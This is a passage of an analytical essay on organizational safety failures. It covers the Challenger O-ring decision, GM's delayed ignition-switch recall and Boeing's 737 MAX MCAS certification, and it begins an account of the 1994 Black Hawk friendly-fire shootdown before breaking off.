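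The people on the call had better evidence but did not assemble it. They compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had field joint damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. That comparison is a little unfair, because all four cold launches came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure at the field joints, and the boosters from one warm flight had sunk. But even among flights at the higher pressure, the Commission's table shows damage on all four cold launches and on two of the eleven warmer ones.

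George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the data and objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. By his own account, he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the call.

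The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. According to Boisjoly, nobody in the room spoke in favor of launching. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided to recommend launching. Lund later testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that night he had found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he could not.

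All the sites had muted their lines, so Marshall's managers heard none of this argument. When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's motor project, was with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. He testified that during the break he argued with them that the motor had not passed tests at such temperatures. After the call he told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy, however, said that just before the break McDonald had asked Kilminster to consider that the secondary ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy too had taken this as a point in favour of launching. Kilminster signed Thiokol's recommendation.

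At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in high seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later told the Rogers Commission that the matter belonged to Level III, which had resolved it, and that no launch rule had been broken. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told Lucas that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the two sides had settled the issue. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore. "That is not the reporting channel," he explained, because Marshall's director was not in the launch chain.

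Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger launched at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at about 31°F. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand motor.

### Vaughan's explanation

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision-making process and the people who ran it. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk because earlier flights had survived. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this a kind of Russian roulette.

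In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that following them led to the disaster. She had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken rules to keep to a schedule. Her explanation of the disaster has three parts.

The first, *normalization of deviance*, is the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. After each unexpected finding, the engineers analysed the damage, calculated that the joint still had a safety margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next damaged ring was then within their past experience. Flights without damage came between the damaged ones, including two immediately before 51-C, which made the risk easier to accept.

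Vaughan calls the second part the *culture of production*. Congress and the White House had promoted the shuttle as a cheap and regular service, and everyone at NASA and its contractors worked within tight budgets and schedules. Engineers assumed that complex machines fly with known flaws, that good arguments include numbers, and that they should follow procedure and accept the decisions of those in charge. Given these assumptions, they did not see continuing to fly as a gamble.

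*Structural secrecy* is the third part. Specialization kept outsiders from judging the work on the joint, each review condensed the material from earlier ones, and the safety staff relied on information from the groups they were supposed to check. So people elsewhere in the organization had no good reason to question what the booster group had come to accept.

In Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers asked on the night of the teleconference for the numerical proof they always asked for. The engineers had incomplete data and were contradicting their own earlier judgments. Once their managers had decided, the engineers thought it was not their place to speak again, and the people at Marshall took their silence for agreement.

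Boisjoly and McDonald rejected the idea that no one had done anything wrong. Boisjoly told the Commission that managers had a right to overrule an engineer, but he believed they had been under great pressure to launch and had made the engineers prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. He later wrote and lectured about the launch as an ethical failure. In his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), McDonald blames managers at both NASA and Thiokol.

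### What separates the accounts

The history of the joint favours Vaughan. If a few managers had hidden a danger that everyone else recognized, the engineers' documents from before January 1986 should show them opposing flights. A few do. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues late in 1985 that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. But when Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that he feared "loss of human life", he asked for a dedicated team, not an end to flights. McDonald himself signed the letter asking Marshall to close the problem. On 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion. They recommended faster work on a solution but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought that briefing alone should have led NASA to act before the next launch. The briefing's conclusions left out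 temperature, but headquarters had much of the history and still let the shuttle fly.

The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry in 1986, disagreed with the Rogers Commission's emphasis on communication. In its view, the basic fault was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had failed to deal with the joint. It also found that NASA's drive towards 24 flights a year had put pressure on the whole agency. Vaughan would accept most of those facts, but she thinks the decisions looked reasonable to the people who made them.

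Some evidence does not fit the account that people were following the rules. NASA required Mulloy to report the launch constraint, and he did not. Lovingood had advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich, so someone at Marshall thought the dispute should go higher. Yet when Reinartz and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone later that night, they did not mention it. Structural secrecy explains why Aldrich would not otherwise have learned of the dispute, but it explains their omission only in the weak sense that they thought no rule required them to tell him.

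The reversal at Thiokol is the best evidence for Boisjoly and McDonald's account. Mason and Lund had heard every argument in the room, so missing information cannot explain it. They also had the power to stop the launch, since Hardy had said he would not go against them. Vaughan's account can explain why the engineers' case sounded weak to them, but they could have kept to the recommendation they had already given. Their motive is harder to establish. Lund said Hardy's and Mulloy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, while Mason said the reaction made little difference to him. Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor, though nobody testified that the managers discussed this during the break.

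The launch might also have gone ahead even if the dispute had reached the top. The officials who said they would have stopped it were testifying after seven deaths, and had a strong motive to believe it. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the flight. But he admitted that on the morning of the launch he had heard about the initial recommendation not to fly below 53°F. Kilminster's signed statement had reassured him, and he told neither Moore nor Aldrich.

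## The GM ignition switch: a safety defect filed as an inconvenience

NASA had at least given the shuttle's booster joint its most serious label, though much of the paperwork still carried the old one. Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew by 2004 that some of the company's small cars could shut off while moving, but they treated this as an inconvenience to customers. GM did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014, after people had died in crashes in which the airbags had not inflated.

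GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, and he summarized the findings for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). He found failures throughout the company. For example, safety staff did not understand how GM had designed its cars.

### One key, two systems

An ignition switch has several positions, including Run, in which the engine and all the electrical systems work, and Accessory, in which the radio works but the engine is off. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion turned so easily that a knee against the key ring could move it from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes.

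The driver also lost the airbags. In slides that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) later published, GM staff noted that the airbags would not deploy unless the ignition was in Run. That design makes sense for a parked car, but in a moving car it made the airbags depend on a switch that another group was responsible for. An engineer could therefore know all about the stalls and still miss the greater danger.

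Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the switch, approved it in 2002 even though turning the key took far less torque (twisting force) than the company's specification required. He signed an email to the supplier "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio". Drawing on Valukas's report, Fortune (2014) wrote that DeGiorgio told nobody the part was below specification, and that Valukas's team could find no one else who knew.

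### What the label decided

In 2004, GM engineers found that a Cobalt stalled repeatedly when the driver grazed the key. One of them asked DeGiorgio whether there was a torque specification and whether the car met it, but he did not reply. That October, according to another set of slides from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM staff opened a formal problem report about a key that might turn while driving. They closed it without action, using a code that meant the part met requirements.

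The engineers did not think that a stall and the loss of power assistance were a safety problem, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. A driver can still steer and brake without assistance, though it takes more strength. The engineers also did not know about the effect on the airbags. They therefore classed the fault as "customer convenience", a phrase from Valukas's report quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

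GM misclassified the safety defect as a convenience problem, and that determined what its staff had to ask next. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator within five business days and promptly recall the cars, as the U.S. Department of Transportation pointed out when it penalized GM for not doing so. The law doesn't require this for a convenience problem, so the engineers asked whether a repair was worth the money.

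They took that question to two committees, CPIT and VAPIR, which considered changes to cars already in production. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) explains that VAPIR included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they would notice when a problem in one system affected another. Someone there could therefore have pointed out that a loose key would disable the airbags. But a presentation for VAPIR on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch.

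One proposal that month was to replace the slot in the head of the key with a hole, so that other objects on the ring would twist the key less. Another was to move the switch on the steering column. *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) reports that DeGiorgio had rejected changes to the switch itself because it was already "very fragile", and puts the cost of a better one at about 90 cents a part and $400,000 for tooling. At a U.S. House hearing in April 2014, a member quoted GM's conclusion that no solution was "an acceptable business case".

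GM opened another investigation of the stalls on 23 June 2005 and closed it five days later with a plan for a service bulletin telling dealers to fit an insert in the key and have customers take things off their key chains. The next day, 29 June, a Cobalt owner wrote to GM's customer service department. Her car had shut off three times while she was driving, and a service manager had reproduced the fault with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. Her letter appears in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

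MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that the decision not to call the fault a safety issue "directly impacted the level of urgency" and the effort that went into solving it. Organizations have to assign a new problem to a team before anyone fully understands it, as when OpenAI first interpreted its 2026 incident as a security matter, so the engineers' first label was a forgivable mistake if they were ready to change it. But the people best placed to correct it worked on airbags, and they had little reason to look into a report about an inconvenient key.

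### The nod and the salute

Valukas wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not establish who had made the decisions, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). He also wrote that the committees rarely kept minutes and that no single person owned any decision, in passages reproduced by the World Socialist Web Site (2014).

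GM employees used the term "GM nod" for when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it. Mary Barra, who had become chief executive in 2014, described the nod to Valukas's team as an empty gesture. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to show that the responsibility belonged to someone else. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas's conclusion: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." The CIA's James Pavitt had said nearly the same about the search for Mihdhar, but he was describing how the work should go.

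A committee can bring specialists together, but its members can also leave each meeting believing that the committee is dealing with the problem. But naming an owner would not necessarily have got the Cobalt's switch fixed in 2005. An owner who also believed that the fault was an inconvenience might have decided sooner that a fix was "not worth the money". The lack of an owner did more harm later, when GM's staff knew that airbags were failing and needed somebody to keep asking why.

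### A new part with an old number

On 26 April 2006 GM finished approving a switch with a new plunger and spring, which made the key harder to turn. DeGiorgio authorized the change but kept the old part number.

People who never open a component rely on its part number to identify it. GM's investigators began to notice in 2007 that Cobalt airbags were failing to deploy, and they later saw that the accident data for cars from before and after the 2008 model year were very different. The ignition switch had the same part number in every car, which implied that the switch was the same and could not explain the difference. Valukas found that the shared part number confused the investigators for years.

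Aubernon's *DeGiorgio* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio told company investigators in 2009 and 2012, and lawyers in a 2013 deposition, that he had not authorized a change to the switch. He has maintained that he did nothing wrong. His denials delayed the investigation, but GM's staff could have taken apart an old switch and a newer one instead of relying on his memory. GM's investigators understood that the part had changed only after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer did this in 2013.

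### The trooper's report

A Wisconsin state trooper had connected the switch to the airbags six years earlier. In a fatal crash there in October 2006, a 2005 Cobalt hit trees and its airbags did not inflate. In a report dated 14 February 2007, the state patrol's reconstruction unit wrote that the switch appeared to have been in Accessory, "preventing the air bags from deploying". The trooper had searched the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and found five complaints of Cobalts switching off, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain.

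GM sent this report to NHTSA in June 2007, so by then someone at the company had a document containing the answer. Valukas found that the investigators had failed to use information in GM's own databases.

The way GM and NHTSA filed what they received made the pattern harder to see. Carmakers sorted their reports into 24 broad codes, none of them for ignition switches, and NHTSA's analysts declined to advise them on which to use. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found these records of the same fault:

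| Date | What the record described | Category |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's knee hit the keys and shut off a Saturn Ion, on three occasions | Unknown, and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder and stalled a Cobalt on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | GM's service bulletin about keys turning by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee hit the key ring and shut off a Pontiac Solstice several times | Electrical |
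| 2007 | The fatal Wisconsin crash, with the trooper's report in the file | None of the listed systems |

NHTSA's contractors chose the categories in the first row, and GM chose the rest.

Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file on the Wisconsin crash in 2007, and neither recorded the trooper's finding. One noted that the car's data recorder showed the power in Accessory mode, but he blamed the airbag failure on the delay between the first and last impacts. In September 2007 another employee proposed investigating airbags in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes and 4 deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had believed the airbags did not deploy because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road.

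NHTSA had classed the airbag failures as a possible safety defect from the beginning, which shows that a better label would not have been enough. The panel asked for continued monitoring. The employee who had written the proposal took this on but left in 2008, and nobody reassigned the job. In February 2010 two other employees read the findings of an investigation into a later Cobalt crash. One did not report them because screening for safety issues was not his job. The other did not remember reading them, but said he would have noted only matters involving engines, power trains and speed control, his own area. From 2012 GM sent most of its documents in a file format that NHTSA's software could not read. Staff noticed only after the recall that the software had not analysed them.

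NHTSA published its review of the case, *NHTSA's Path Forward*, on 5 June 2015. According to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015), NHTSA admitted that the airbag design had been "contrary to the expectations" of its investigators. Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015) reported that NHTSA also complained that GM had given it little information and had invoked legal privilege, but conceded that its staff had not pushed back. NHTSA found no individual at fault.

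### How many people died

GM at first counted 13 deaths. Its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries out of 4,343 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

The fund had to decide whether the switch was the proximate cause of each crash, but Feinberg's staff worked quickly, made no technical evaluations and disregarded any negligence by the driver. Autoblog (2015) reported that 61 per cent of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as alcohol or an unworn seatbelt. Some of the 124 people might therefore have died even if the switch had worked properly. The fund could also have missed deaths, because it counted a death only if somebody filed a claim and could connect the crash to the switch.

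### Cost and legal caution

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called Valukas's report "an elaborate whitewash" in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). It argued that GM could not have believed stalling was merely inconvenient. A federal court had ruled against the company in 1976 over a part whose failure stopped the engine, and stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. The group added that a safer switch design had existed in 2001 and that Valukas had not established who rejected it. On this view, GM's managers were saving money and used the inconvenience label as an excuse.

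Valukas says the engineers weighed costs only because they had not recognized a safety defect. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, Barra said Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost. This is persuasive about the airbags, since people can't knowingly trade away safety if they haven't noticed the danger, but less so about the stalls. The Cobalt owner who wrote to GM in June 2005 did not mention airbags and still saw that a car shutting off in traffic could kill someone. Notes from the period also show NHTSA indicating that carmakers might have to recall cars for stalling. Cost could have mattered without anyone at GM being dishonest, because people have little reason to question the label "inconvenience" when it saves their department money.

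At the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), Senator Claire McCaskill blamed the lawyers. She said that a culture of "lawyering up" and limiting liability one lawsuit at a time had killed customers. GM's outside lawyers had warned by 2011 that the company might face punitive damages for leaving the problem unfixed for so many years, but its investigation still made little progress. When a company learns of a death through a lawsuit, the case goes first to people whose job is to limit what the company pays, and they can settle it without anyone repairing the car.

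GM was paying Valukas, and his law firm already worked for the company, which is a reason for caution about his finding that Barra and other top executives knew few details. The Inspector General's auditors worked independently of GM, and their audit confirms the trooper's report and the miscoded records. They did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew.

Misclassification, and to a lesser extent cost, explains the delay from 2004 to 2006 fairly well. It explains much less of the delay after 2007. By then GM's investigators knew that airbags were failing in fatal crashes, and by 2011 they also suspected the switch. The later delay is better explained by the lack of anyone responsible for the problem, DeGiorgio's denials and the lawyers' habit of treating each death as a separate case. None of these excuses the last ten months. GM's staff knew in 2013 that the switch had changed,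 but when the case finally reached the committee that decided on recalls, its members did not at first hear that anyone had died.

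## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety arguments resting on other people's assumptions

GM's engineers misjudged the ignition switch because they did not know that the airbags depended on it. Boeing's engineers did know, and had written down, that the safety of a new piece of flight software on the 737 MAX depended on pilots noticing and correcting the problem within seconds if the software went wrong. One of Boeing's test pilots had already taken too long to do this in a simulator.

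On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the 737 MAX two years earlier, grounded it three days after the second crash.

Much of this section comes from two inquiries into how the FAA approved the design. Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which also summarizes the accident investigators' reports. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

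### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the aircraft handling like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

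Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, when the wings lose lift. In March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that gave the software more authority over the stabilizer at low speed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described a change "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

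The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft for its return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated nose-down commands as the first two safety issues.

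### The designers relied on the pilots

Aviation engineers classify a failure by how bad its effects could be, from minor to catastrophic, and the class determines how unlikely they must show the failure to be. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which set the limit at one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that the aircraft was in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only about one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this non-standard and thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights.

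The hazard class depended on what the pilots would do. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they respond to a fault, often for one second to recognize it and three more to react. Boeing treated those four seconds as a prediction of how quickly an airline pilot would respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds could face more than twice that movement, unless the software reached its limit first. Boeing also assumed that pilots would undo the movement each time, and concluded that several false activations were no worse than one.

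Boeing could have tested this by putting airline pilots in a simulator and simulating a failed sensor with all the alarms it would set off. But nobody designed a test of how people would cope with MCAS, and Boeing's analysis did not properly allow for the other alarms. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board called for better flight testing of such systems, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

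There was already evidence against the four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figure. The three-second part went back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots, published in 2013, had found much longer times even for events the pilots were expecting. Boeing's internal records, which the House Transportation Committee obtained, contained further warnings:

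| Date | Who raised it | Evidence or question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator | He took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 |
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA | Could the failure of a single sensor affect MCAS? | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
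| June 2016 | A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA | MCAS had worked against the pilot on a test flight, and false sensor readings could make it dangerous | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concern |
| June 2016 | Another engineer, after the same flight | Was repeated activation a safety issue? | A colleague thought not, though he saw that a pilot could end up far out of trim |

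Teal told the Committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know about the simulator result, or that the system relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. He said he had depended on the programme's engineers, whom he did not supervise.

Two formal analyses could have revealed the sensor problem. Boeing's study of combined failures included one case involving these sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not redo the study after adding MCAS, and the study never covered false readings from one sensor while the other worked. The second analysis, required for new versions of old aircraft, had to cover whatever Boeing had changed and whatever the changes affected. It did not have to cover the sensors, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them,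 even though they affected MCAS.

### The training officials did not know what pilots would face

The FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluated the training Boeing proposed for MAX pilots. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch without simulator training. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

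Hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Transportation Committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Leaving MCAS out of the manual made sense only if pilots could handle a malfunction without knowing the software existed. The board could have questioned this assumption, and the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group was responsible for evaluating assumptions about how crews would respond. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, removing MCAS from the draft manual left the board unable to judge what training pilots needed. The 2012 simulator result would have been the obvious evidence to show the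 board, but the Committee found no sign that Boeing had shared it with the FAA.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the flight deck, who was not busy flying the aircraft, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

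On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give MAX pilots a procedure for a stabilizer moving on its own. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew still could not recover. This suggests that a paragraph in the manual might not have been enough. If the stabilizer has moved a long way and the plane is flying fast, pilots who have cut the stabilizer's power may need great force to turn it back with a hand wheel. The crash is not a clean test of whether earlier disclosure would have helped, though, because the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

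Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, but the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The assumption had to hold for less experienced pilots too, since airlines would have them fly the aircraft.

### The regulator relied on the manufacturer

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, these *authorized representatives* were company employees who judged on the agency's behalf whether designs met FAA rules. Boeing's delegated organization had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated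 those as well.

The FAA relied on assessments that Boeing had not fully updated. Boeing based the MCAS safety assessment on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not revise the assessment because it regarded high speed as the critical case. The FAA also received the hazard information too late to influence the design, and only as a summary. The detailed assumptions were in internal Boeing documents.

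FAA engineers could have asked for those documents and challenged the assumptions about pilots. The authorized representatives were better placed to do so, since at least four knew about the simulator result. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle problems inside the company first. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

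The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that delegation, which most aviation authorities use, need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. It found that the FAA had some information about MCAS, but that this had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The reviewers believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

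In a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cable from engine fragments, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's approach. Senior FAA managers had this advice and overruled it, so better communication would not have changed the outcome.

### Two valid arguments and one false premise

The design of MCAS and the pilot training both relied on the assumption that an airline pilot would recognize an MCAS malfunction and correct it within about four seconds. The designers argued that a false activation would then do little harm, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. The argument for the training was that pilots could handle a malfunction with the skills they already had, so they did not need to know about MCAS.

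In both arguments, the conclusion follows if P is true, but P was false for the crews of both fatal flights. P was an *unchecked assumption*, because nobody had both the task of testing it and the information to do so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing kept such assumptions in internal sheets, apart from its system for tracking design requirements, and saw no obvious process for checking that they remained true as the design changed.

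Acting on the second argument, about training, also weakened the first. It made P less likely to be true, because pilots who had never heard of MCAS were less likely to recognize it when it went wrong.

Adding a reviewer protects against a false premise only if the reviewer tests that premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the premise has a 10% chance of being false and that an independent reviewer would catch 90% of such errors. The chance that the premise is false and the reviewer misses it is then 1%. If the reviewer takes the premise from the manufacturer's documents, the chance stays at 10%, however carefully the reviewer checks everything else. The same is true of any safeguard that one organization relies on another to provide without checking it, such as the isolation a contractor was supposed to provide for AI tests in 2026.

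### Concealment and commercial pressure

The House Transportation Committee emphasized money and secrecy much more. The contract with Southwest Airlines required Boeing to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA demanded simulator training. With 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, that could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The Committee also accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment".

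The clearest evidence of concealment concerns a different feature, an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By August 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. It decided to delay the fix until 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing's manual for Lion Air described the alert as though it worked. Boeing knew about the fault and whom to tell, so divided work does not explain this. However, the alert was not a required safety feature, and a working alert would not have stopped MCAS from activating.

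Republicans on the Committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the documents the report quotes are harder to dismiss than the language it uses to describe events. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the international reviewers also found that Boeing had withheld key information. The reviewers themselves used milder wording and wrote mostly about fragmented documents and inadequate communication. In 2021 Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, over what two of its pilots had told FAA training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, in 2022.

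Commercial pressure best explains what happened with the training, since Boeing's own notes from the 2013 meeting state the motive. It explains the design less well. Boeing's engineers heard the warnings about the sensor and repeated activation, and those who dismissed them seem to have believed that pilots would cope. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance. Keeping information from the FAA also cannot explain why Teal, Boeing's own chief project engineer, did not know how MCAS worked, although he had an obvious reason to play down what he knew.

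If Boeing had sent the FAA the simulator result, someone there might have challenged the assumption that pilots would respond in time, which could have prevented the crashes. Even without the Southwest contract, the engineers could still have considered high speed the critical case and left the safety assessment out of date. But the contract gave Boeing a reason not to examine pilot response times too closely, because proof that pilots needed ten seconds would have supported requiring the simulator training it was trying to avoid.

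## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and why more watchers can mean less watching

The FAA officials who could have questioned Boeing's assumption about pilots had seen little of the evidence against it. On 14 April 1994, the crew of a US Air Force radar plane were much better informed. They knew that two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were flying in northern Iraq, and they were in radio contact with two US fighter pilots who had found unidentified aircraft there. Nobody on the plane told the pilots that the aircraft might be American. The pilots shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

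All these aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and its allies enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft to protect Kurdish refugees. An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the congressional audit office, later corrected the board on several points. Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, wrote the best-known account, *Friendly Fire* (2000). He concluded that the people involved had behaved much as anyone would expect.

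### What the radar crew knew

The Black Hawk pilots reported to the radar plane, an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), when they entered the zone and again when they left Zakhu, a town near the border, for Irbil, much deeper inside. About an hour after the helicopters entered, two F-15 fighters entered to check the zone for hostile aircraft. The F-15 pilots believed no friendly helicopters were there.

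Two minutes later the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, picked up a low, slow contact on his radar. He reported it to the AWACS, and the controllers replied that they had no radar contact there. When he reported it again, a controller said he now had returns there but did not suggest whose they were. The pilots also sent electronic queries that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Wickson got one friendly answer that lasted about a second, and he attributed it to a fault in the system.

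Wickson then flew past the helicopters, saw them for three or four seconds and took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm this, and May answered "tally two". May later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. Wickson told the AWACS that he and May were about to attack, and each pilot fired one missile.

The AWACS began receiving friendly signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown, according to the tape GAO reviewed. The signals were intermittent at first and then continuous for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

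Several people on board had some duty to notice the helicopters or to speak up. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe what each did:

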